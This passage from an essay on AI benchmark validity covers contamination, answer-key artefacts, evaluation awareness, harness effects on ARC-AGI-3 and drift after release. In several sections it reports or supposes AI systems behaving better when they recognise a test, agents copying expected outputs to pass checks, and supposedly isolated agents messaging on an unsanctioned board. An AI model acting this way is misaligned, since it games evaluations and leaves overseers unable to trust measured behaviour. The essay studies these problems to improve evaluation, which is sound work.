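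Weak items are hard to remove because a filter built with one model gives little protection against a better one. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each of 11,990 items, in eight random orders, and discarded any item that it answered correctly at least five times. Without the questions, Haiku then scored 20.4% on the 8,128 remaining items, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, uses a majority vote of three strong models, which reduces the effect of any single model's quirks but would presumably still give little protection against a better model.

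Rewriting the wrong options didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy without the questions fell to 16.8%, well below chance, so the new wording had apparently created a clue that led models to wrong options. On LEXam, a Swiss law benchmark, models scored no better than chance without the questions, because its options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question.

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model judges whether it matches the official one. They compared both this method and multiple-choice scoring with a reliable program for checking answers to difficult mathematics problems. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the program, even a matching model with 1.7 billion weights reached 0.97, while multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26. The method works only for questions that have a definite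 answer without the options, so evaluators have to discard or rewrite questions such as "Which of the following is true?"

### Test questions in the training data

A model sometimes answers test items correctly because those items, or close copies, were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it is the most direct way for a dataset's accidental patterns to get into a fixed model's weights. During training, before the test begins, the model might memorise individual answers or learn that B is usually correct.

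SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. The problems and the programmers' original fixes were public, so web text collected for training can easily include them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) said the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

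The benchmark had faulty tests as well as contamination. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks) had tests that rejected working code. Such tests can increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. For example, a test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. A good programmer would probably fail, while a model that remembers the original fix would use the right name and pass. The best scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of that rise could be due to better memory rather than better programming.

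An outsider can't usually inspect the training data, but sometimes the model's own probabilities reveal that it has seen a test. Oren and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items. Most datasets would be equally good in any order, so a model that has never seen one has no reason to prefer the published order. A model that trained on the published file may find that order more probable. The evaluator joins all the items into one long text, calculates its probability under the model, then does the same for m random orders. The p-value is

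p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the published one) / (m + 1)

Suppose she tries 999 random orders and the published one is more probable than all of them. Then p is 0.001, which means a model without any exposure would give such a result once in a thousand tests. To get a smaller value, she would need to try more orders. Oren and colleagues also describe a version that splits the dataset into pieces, which takes less computation and detects contamination more reliably.

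*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several open models with about 7 billion weights, using a threshold of 0.001. All of them except the base version of Gemma showed signs of contamination on at least some of the multilingual datasets. The test doesn't measure how much contamination raised the scores, and it can miss contamination if the model saw the items in a different order. It also needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide.

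Evaluators can also contaminate later models by testing earlier ones. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 private questions to a hosted model in March, and the provider keeps the conversations and trains its next version on some of them. If she sends the same questions to the new version in September, it may already have been trained on them, even though each version's weights were fixed during its test. With a training cycle as short as Cursor's five hours, this could happen within a few days.

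The harm is limited if the logs contain only questions, but a developer may have people or a stronger model write good answers to them. An evaluator who replies "No, the answer is B" also adds the correct answer to the logs. Answer matching sends the official answer to the grading model, but Chandak's smallest matching model could run on the evaluator's own computer, which would avoid that leak.

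To check for this slow loop, she could write 100 new questions of similar difficulty and give both sets to both versions of the model. Suppose the new version does 10 points better on the old questions but only 2 points better on the new ones. The 8-point gap would be suspicious, though with only 100 questions in each set it could still be chance.

### Practice with the test's format

A developer can improve a model's score without using any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine the effects of training on the same kind of task, for example by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. They don't consider this cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair if some models have trained on such tasks much more than others.

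They tested 56 base models, which had not yet gone through the training that turns a model into an assistant. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. To compare old and new ones fairly, they fitted a formula for accuracy:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c_e is the amount at which the model starts to do better than chance, and r is the score for guessing. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one. θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

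The team then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. For MMLU, the training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which shrank the newer models' advantage to about half a point on each test, too small to be significant.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had memorised MMLU itself. ARC and HellaSwag normally have no lettered options in this setting. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and takes the most probable one. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage on either test. When the team presented the same questions with the letters A to D, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats. Most of the newer models'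 lead on MMLU also disappeared when the team removed the letters.

I am persuaded that much of the apparent progress on MMLU was skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge. The evidence from GSM8K is less clear, because the extra training there used some 600,000 mathematics problems, and a model trained on that many may become better at mathematics, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Testing models after the same extra training also shows developers which base model would be better after further training, whereas an ordinary test is meant to show customers how good the finished product is now. The team found similar results for 36 chat and instruction models, but all of these models are several generations old.

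Giving models equal practice is a useful check for open models, because anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them. Evaluators can test closed models with less computing power by asking the same questions with and without answer options and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

### Recognising a test from a single item

Some artefacts show that an item belongs to a test. Ordinary users are unlikely to end a request with "Answer with a single letter" or to have an inbox in which every email is relevant to one ethical dilemma. A model can detect such cues within a single item, so clearing the context between items doesn't prevent this.

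Recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, matters most in tests of how a model behaves. Suppose a model would deceive its user in 10% of risky situations, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test items, the evaluators will observe deception in only 2% of them:

observed rate = (1 − 0.80) × 10% = 2%

If the model mistakes one real situation in ten for a test, the rate in actual use will be 9%. Adding more test items would make the measured rate more precise, but it would still differ from the rate in actual use.

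*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models rated how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, which means that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people found it easier to judge transcripts of agents using tools than ordinary chats.

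The models were answering a direct question, however, and might not otherwise consider whether they were being tested. Recognising a test also doesn't have to change what a model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

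The problem had begun to limit safety testing by early 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often mentioned that it was being tested, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real tendencies without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment.

Counting such mentions is a reasonable first check, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to remove the cues by rewriting each item to resemble a real request, ask a separate model or a group of people whether they can still tell the difference, and see whether the behaviour changes. If deception rises from 2% to 8% as the items become more realistic, the lower figure was mostly an artefact of the test.

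### Choosing versions by their test scores

Even if a model can't adapt to a test, its developers can raise its score by reporting only the best of several versions. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of the model that guesses evenly, each with an expected score of 55% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points on a test of 100 questions. The best of the 20 will score about 61% on average. If the developer reports only that score, about six points of it are luck. The same arithmetic applies whether the versions differ in their checkpoints, instructions or settings.

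Fresh questions usually expose this kind of luck, because the winning version should fall back to 55%. A skewed answer key is more troublesome. If the key favours B, a version that tends to guess B will probably win the comparison, and win again on new questions from the same source. By choosing that version, the developer builds the artefact into the product without training on any test items or noticing the skew. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures partly by comparing benchmark results, so such selection can affect a model from an early stage.

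*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) is the best-known complaint about selection. It concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. The operators let some companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by chance.

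They also objected that a few companies received far more of the data. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In one of their experiments, training on such data raised a model's results by up to 112% in relative terms.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was already public and that any company could submit as many models as it liked. It also objected, fairly, that the 112% figure came from a separate benchmark with an automatic judge, not from votes on its site. Allowing unlimited submissions is a weaker defence, because a company with 27 variants ready gains more from it than a university with one.

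Private testing can also be useful, since it helps a company find the version that people really prefer. New votes after release will correct a rating that was too high by luck, but not one raised by a taste that voters share, such as a liking for long and cheerful answers. A company that chooses among many variants will tend to find the one that best suits this taste.

A developer can keep most of the luck out of a reported score by choosing a version with one set of questions and reporting its score on another set that nobody has used for any decision. Outsiders can't easily verify this, so they also need to know how many versions the developer tried. To detect a shared skew, the second set has to come from different authors and have a randomly ordered answer key.

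## When does a system learn from a test while taking it?

Guessing habits, memorised questions and lucky selection can all change a stateless system's score. A system that keeps something from earlier items can also learn during the test, including accidental patterns such as B usually being correct. How much it can learn depends on what the harness lets it keep, which may be only a few solved examples in the prompt, or every earlier question, a folder of files, or changes to the weights.

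### Solved examples in the prompt

Evaluators often put a few solved examples before each test question, a method called few-shot prompting. Each test question still gets a fresh context, so one can't affect another, but the model can pick up an accidental pattern from the solved examples.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3's learning from examples in its prompt was unstable. They gave a version with 2.7 billion weights four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label new ones. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

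The model favoured labels that were common in the examples, and especially labels that came last. After three positive reviews and then one negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On a test of facts, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. On a task with 14 topics, going from no examples to one cut average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's topic.

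To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, an unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a review gets 60% positive and 40% negative. The corrected values are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

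Newer models are much less sensitive to order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation between orders averaged 2.0 points, almost as much as the 2.3 points between sets of examples. For GPT-5-nano, the standard deviation between orders was 2.3 points. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about six points, enough to reverse a close ranking. A developer could also gain a little by choosing the order. The order that scored best on practice questions did nearly as well on the test as the best possible order, but an order that suited one mathematics test gave no advantage on another. The study did not include any full-size frontier models.

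Models that are less sensitive to order may still use patterns in the examples. Nowak and colleagues, who replaced option letters with dashes, also built a test in which a pattern was the only thing to learn. Its 1,000 questions are made of random words, and each has four random options, one of which they marked correct at random. The prompt contained five solved questions of the same kind. The team then moved the correct answers to the same position in the examples and the test question.

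The correct answers to the five examples all had the same letter, and a model that ignored them would score 25%. All 13 open models averaged at least 40%, and some passed 95%. OpenAI's gpt-oss models referred to the example answers in their written reasoning, while Qwen3-8B used the pattern without mentioning it. When the team used dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, the models' median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, though a few stayed near 50%. The weights never changed and no two test questions shared a context, so five examples were enough to teach a model the artefact.

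Examples can also strengthen a preference that the model already has. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o classified learners as "sensing" or "intuitive" from their conversations. With examples in the prompt, it recognised 112 of 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly less than it would have scored by answering "sensing" every time. For another pair of learning styles, the examples reversed the model's earlier preference. GPT-4o is an old model now, but it is still worth counting the errors for each label, because overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias.

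Current models rarely need examples to follow a format, so the simplest remedy is to leave the examples out. An evaluator who keeps them can draw a new set for every question, with balanced labels in random order.

### Several questions in one context

Some harnesses save money by putting many questions into one prompt. The model then sees a large part of the test at once and could learn from it without any feedback. If the prompt contained all 100 questions of the skewed test, the model could notice, as a person could, that most of the answers it was sure of were B.

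In practice, the better-documented effect is that questions interfere with one another. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put two to twelve questions into one prompt and asked 34 models to answer them in turn. Every question appeared once in each position, so none had the advantage of always coming first.

| Model | Test | One question at a time | Several at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.2% | 96.2% |
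| DeepSeek-R1 | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Competition-style problems (MATH500) | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Competition-style problems (MATH500) | 93.0% | 66.8% |

The gap between the two smaller models was 1.6 points when they answered one question at a time and grew to 22 points when they answered several. Pan and colleagues mainly blame "overthinking", in which a model writes far more reasoning than a problem needs. The token limit is probably not the main reason, because raising it from 32,000 to 128,000 made almost no difference.

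Reading many questions together doesn't always lower a model's accuracy. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives models a group of questions with one shared pool of options. When the wrong options came from unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on a reading test as it did with ordinary multiple choice. When the questions in a group were related, models did worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse because it chose options that belonged to other questions. Among the answers it chose from a question's own options, 90.2% were correct, close to its 91.6% on the ordinary test. So whether accuracy drops seems to depend on whether the questions need long reasoning or are easy to confuse.

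Shared options also make the answers depend on one another. Each option can be right for only one question in the group, so a model that is sure of two answers can rule out those options for the other questions. This strategy is legitimate in that format, but it means the score no longer measures how well the model answers each question alone.

Repetition may have a subtler influence on a model's answers. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on screenshots of repeated cards in which one value broke the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often described the odd value correctly in their reasoning, then concluded that it must match the others and answered incorrectly. The cards were parts of one item rather than separate test questions, but the same tendency to complete patterns could plausibly affect a model's eleventh answer after ten B's in a row.

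### Agents, files and stored notes

Agents can leave information behind in many more places. Suppose a coding agent discovers during its first task that the tests compare its output with a file called expected.json, and saves a note about this. If the harness starts the second task on the same machine, the agent may find the note and copy the expected output instead of solving the problem. Starting a new chat doesn't prevent this, because the note is still on the disk.

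Installed software, open logins, background programs and product memory can carry information between tasks in the same way. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system's behaviour depends on its tools and permissions, and they count memorised facts, such as an API key (a password that lets software use a service), as part of its state. An agent that finds such a key in one task could use it to skip the hard part of the next.

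Running agents on separate machines does not isolate them if they can reach a common channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes supposedly isolated agents in a cyber evaluation exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board.

Whether carrying information over is a fault depends on what the test should measure. In Asawa and colleagues' radio task, a system has to report silent transmitters as well as active ones. In their example, the seventh scan of the airwaves shows two signals, but a good answer also lists a third transmitter at 395 MHz because it appeared in two of the first six scans. A system that forgot each scan would keep missing silent transmitters, so memory is part of the skill. In a set of 90 unrelated coding problems, however, the same kind of memory would let the agent exploit expected.json 89 times.

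### Training on the test questions

Some systems change their weights during the test, which is called test-time training. Unlike ordinary contamination, it happens openly and usually without the official answers. Two versions of it affect the score very differently.

One version trains on each item separately. It became popular on ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet's 2019 set of coloured-grid puzzles, which the SEAL team also used. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) turned each puzzle into a small training set by hiding one of its solved pairs of grids and having the model predict it from the others. They added variations, such as rotated grids, and trained an adapter on this set. The model used that adapter to solve the puzzle and a different adapter for the next one.

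Test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 test in a 2024 competition, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a higher score, 55.5%, from the team MindsAI. In 2025, a team from Nvidia won on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using synthetic puzzles and test-time training on a model with only 4 billion weights.

The other version trains on the whole test. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues described in 2025, the model answers every question many times. The software has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

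Suppose the model answers a mathematics question 100 times, giving "12" 40 times, "15" 35 times, and other numbers the rest of the time. Training rewards the most common answer, 12, until the model gives it almost every time. Accuracy on that question rises from 40% to nearly 100% if 12 is right, but falls from 35% to nearly zero if 15 is right. The method therefore helps when the model's most common answer is usually correct.

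It could also teach the model an artefact. In the example of the 100 questions with the skewed key, the model knows 40 answers, of which 28 are B and four are each of the other letters. On the 60 questions where it guesses evenly, chance decides which letter wins the vote, so each letter wins about 15 times. The software would then treat B as correct for about 43 questions and each other letter as correct for about 19. Training might strengthen a general preference for B, even though the system was never given any official answers.

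Supporters can argue that such scores are comparable with those of fixed models because the system had no access to the answers, and people also adjust to a test as they take it. A company with thousands of unanswered customer questions could train on them in the same way, so the ability to get better results from the same questions is useful outside benchmarks too.

The objection is that a fixed model answers question 37 using only question 37, while a system that trained on the whole test has also practised on the other 99. That system has also used far more computing power. Its score describes weights adapted to this particular test, but a customer who sends one new question won't get a model that has practised on it.

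The objection is much weaker for the ARC method. The weights change, but nothing passes from one puzzle to the next, so the independence argument still holds. A fixed model can also read the same solved grids in its context. It seems fair to compare the two scores as long as the reports give the cost of each.

A fair comparison is harder when a system trains on the whole test. Evaluators can let the fixed model answer each question as many times as the other system did, then take its most common answer. In the mathematics example, the fixed model would also answer 12, so voting alone provides part of the gain. Evaluators can then give the trained model new questions from a different source. The improvement is probably real if it also appears on those questions; otherwise, it may come from quirks of the original test.

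### A test of learning inside a game

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning during the test. Its designers planned it partly to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Each item is a small game, called an environment, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

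The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a strong human tester took h actions to finish a level and the system took a, then the system's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap just above the human level. A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a lucky win on the first adds little.

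The designers wanted lessons to carry over between levels of a game but not between games. They checked whether a single program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The system should therefore be reset only between games, because if it forgot everything between levels, it would lose what the test is meant to measure.

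The Foundation also had to prevent systems from learning the games beforehand. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on older ARC puzzles contained phrases such as "Green (3)", which used ARC's number for each colour. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour numbers, so the model had presumably seen a good deal of ARC material in training. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published 25 easier demonstration games and kept 110 others private, deliberately giving those different rules.

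When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. A model's score could depend heavily on its harness. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed after studying a few of the games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that scores with a specially built harness mostly reflect its designers' ingenuity, so it decided to use a minimal harness for official scores.

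### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The weights were fixed in both cases, but the harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work Astra could use, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. These were often very short, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. Any reasoning that Astra left out of its notes was lost by the next move. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's software to keep Astra's hidden reasoning available from one move to the next. When a game became long, the software also condensed the history, a process called compaction.

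| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Even with reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

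Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation for such gaps. The official harness at the time deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

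OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, and the Foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress. The company also reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it's unclear how much each contributed. But Astra's results on the private games support the same conclusion, and ARC Prize ran those tests itself.

There is a reasonable case for each harness. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows why that matters. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

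An identical interface can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Human testers could also remember their thoughts between moves. The Provider Adapter score is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether to use Astra as OpenAI sells it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

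The gap shows that keeping earlier reasoning helps, but not why. Astra may have learned more about each game, or it may have avoided working out the same things repeatedly. An extra run that cleared all state between levels would help distinguish these explanations. If Astra then needed many more actions on the fourth level, it must have been using what it had learned on the first three.

### Running a test with and without its history

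Before each item, the harness should restore the whole system to the same starting point. This includes the context, memory store, files, installed software, logins, and any weights or adapters that can change. In a test like ARC-AGI-3, an item is an entire game. An evaluator can check the reset by putting a made-up word in the first item and asking for it in the second. If the system produces the word, the reset was incomplete, but failing to produce it doesn't prove that everything was reset.

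The evaluator should then record everything that persists when the system runs normally. This is easy for a notes file but harder for a commercial model. Even ARC Prize couldn't read the hidden reasoning that Astra carried from move to move. When nobody outside the company can inspect parts of the history, the report can at least say which parts and name the setting.

The order of the items should vary as well. Pan's method of rotating the questions puts each one in every position but mostly leaves the same questions next to each other, so some random orders are worth adding. If the items have labels, grouping them by label may have a different effect from alternating the labels. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), which asks models for the most common label in a set, uses seven such arrangements.

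Finally, she runs the same system on the same items with its history and without it. Continual Learning Bench uses the difference between the two scores as its measure of gain. She reports both scores, because a system can learn a lot and still do badly. On that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2%, but it reached only 3.5% on a scale where GPT-5.4 without any history scores zero.

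A gain shows that the system learned something, but what it learned could be an artefact. Suppose an evaluator writes four multiple-choice questions about the accountant's company, one for each quarter, and reveals the correct answer after each. The company's financial year starts in April. Without its history, the system assumes a January start and gets all four wrong. With its history, it misses the first question and gets the other three right, a gain of three.

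The system may have worked out when the financial year starts. But if the correct answer was B every time, it may only have learned to choose B. To find out which, the tester makes two more versions of the test. In one, she moves the correct answers to B, D, A and C. In the other, she keeps every correct answer at B but asks about four unrelated companies, whose financial years start in different months, none of them January.

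| Version of the test | Correct letters | Gain if it learned the April start | Gain if it learned the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B, B, B, B | 3 | 3 |
| Answers moved | B, D, A, C | 3 | 0 |
| Unrelated companies | B, B, B, B | 0 | 3 |

The system has learned about the company if the gain survives a change of letters, and it has learned the letter if the gain survives a change of company. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a stricter check of the same kind. A small black square marks the correct option in the solved examples but a wrong one in the test question, so a model that relies on the square gets the answer wrong.

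The evaluator can rotate the four questions to check whether the system missed the first one because it was the hardest. If the system always misses whichever question comes first, the cause is the missing history and not the question.

A real system may learn a little of both. If its gain falls from three to two when the answers move, one of its correct answers probably depended on the letter. But four questions are too few to be sure, since a system that guessed at random would get the last three right in one run out of 64. The evaluator would need many sets of questions about different companies, with a full reset between sets.

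## What happens to evaluation if models learn after release?

An evaluator can reset a system before every test, but customers use the version that has kept learning. If that version's behaviour has changed since the last test, the published results no longer describe it. An assistant that saves notes about a user can already change in this way on a small scale.

### A coding assistant after six months

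CodeBot is a hypothetical coding assistant in an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay. People use it for six months after release, and its weights change whenever they accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Evaluators who tested it before release found that it refused to write malware, gave only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and wrote secure code by default.

During that time, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. It also starts refusing less as users push back on its refusals. It may even learn to behave more cautiously when it recognises a safety test, in which case a new test might show nothing wrong.

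CodeBot's drift is hypothetical, but researchers have seen some similar effects from fine-tuning, which also changes a finished model's weights. The best evidence is for weakened refusals. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, quotes a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can damage a model's safety training. She also cites Jack Morris, who turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a raw pretrained model by training it on a small collection of web text. These findings show that refusals can weaken without anyone attacking them. But a person chose to run the training in both cases, so the results don't show how fast refusals would weaken in a product that learned from its users.

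The parallels are looser for models whose knowledge grows after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues collect cases in which training a model on one thing also changed something else about it. Rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model mention goblins more often. Fine-tuning on specific kinds of misbehaviour made models misbehave in much broader contexts, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding computer code to pretraining data improved reasoning in ordinary language. But none of these cases shows an assistant getting better at hacking by talking to security researchers.

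Models already recognise many tests, and the experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest that this can change their behaviour. But those models acquired the ability during their developers' training. To learn it from ordinary use, CodeBot would need a reason to treat tests differently, such as evaluators penalising harmful answers that customers praise. That is plausible but still conjecture.

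Some drift also occurs with fixed weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's safety behaviour can weaken during a long conversation, which attackers exploit, and that its accuracy can fall as the context grows. These changes disappear when the session ends, whereas CodeBot's would remain.

### How much drift can a test detect?

The obvious remedy is to test CodeBot again. Suppose evaluators send it 500 harmful requests at release and 500 more six months later. It refuses 98% the first time and 95% the second. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, they divide it by its standard error:

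z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests, and p̄ is the combined refusal rate, 96.5%. The standard error is 1.16 percentage points, so z = 3/1.16, or about 2.6. By the usual standard, a z above 1.96 counts as a real difference, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. If CodeBot had refused 97% in the second test, z would be about 1.0, and the evaluators could not rule out chance.

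| Later refusal rate | Harmful answers per 500 requests | z | Chance of detecting a true fall of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 15, up from 10 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 96% | 20, up from 10 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 95% | 25, up from 10 | 2.6 | 73% |

A fall from 98% to 97% means 50% more harmful answers. Evaluators would need about 3,800 requests in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Each update also needs to be compared with the release version, because comparisons with the previous month can miss a gradual change. If refusals fall by one point a month, the change from one month to the next never exceeds about z = 1.0, but the total fall since release reaches z = 2.6 after three months. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, therefore scores every update against the starting checkpoint. It also counts the individual cases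 that got worse, because an average can hide them. To separate the effect of the order of updates from ordinary variation between training runs, it repeats the training with a different random seed.

Using the same 500 requests each time would make the test more sensitive. Suppose CodeBot now answers five requests that it used to refuse, and refuses none that it used to answer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time, so even a one-point fall in the refusal rate would be close to significant. With 15 such changes, the probability would be below one in 10,000. But reusing the requests is risky when the system can learn from them.

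### When the test becomes training material

A system that keeps learning could discover over several rounds of testing that B is usually the right answer.

The same could happen in a safety test. Suppose most of the 500 harmful requests begin with "For a novel I am writing", which real users rarely say, and evaluators mark every harmful answer as bad. Over repeated tests, CodeBot might learn to refuse requests with that opening, which is an artefact of the dataset. Its refusal rate in the test could rise to 100% while it refused fewer harmful requests from customers.

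Chan warns that models might overfit to repeated evaluations, especially when feedback is implicit and the evaluation becomes part of the learning signal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay raises the same concern about continuous evaluation. Neither measures this overfitting in a deployed system. However, Asawa and colleagues found that agents often overfit to what they had just observed, so overfitting could also affect systems that only keep notes.

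Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by copying the whole system, including its memory store, switching off learning in the copy, testing it and then deleting it. CodeBot then learns nothing from the test, but the developer still learns which updates pass. If the developer releases only those updates, it will tend to keep the ones that happen to suit the test, just as choosing the best of 20 versions favors those that got lucky or whose guessing habits happen to match the answers. Outside evaluators could detect this by holding back a set of requests that never influences release decisions and replacing it regularly.

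Evaluators could also change details that should make no difference and check that the model behaves the same way, a method software engineers call metamorphic testing. Chan's example is a driverless car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. For CodeBot, they could remove the words about the novel and see whether it still refuses. Chan points out that nobody has yet applied this method to continual learning. She also lists cheap, frequent evaluations that do not cause overfitting as an open problem.

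### Forecasting where a system will go

If each of a million customers had a personal version of CodeBot, one round of testing would require 500 million answers. Even if no version had changed, about 25,000 versions would show a statistically significant drop by chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to retest a general-purpose system after every update if it learns separately for each user. They propose that evaluators study the paths such a system could change along and try to predict which one it is on.

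A system's behavioural profile, written b_{s,t}, covers what it can do and what it tends to do after turn t of session s. The profile summarises the full internal state z_{s,t}, which is too large to inspect usefully, much as psychologists describe a person by stable traits instead of by genes and past experiences. As CodeBot learns, its profile changes, and the profiles of copies with different users change in different ways.

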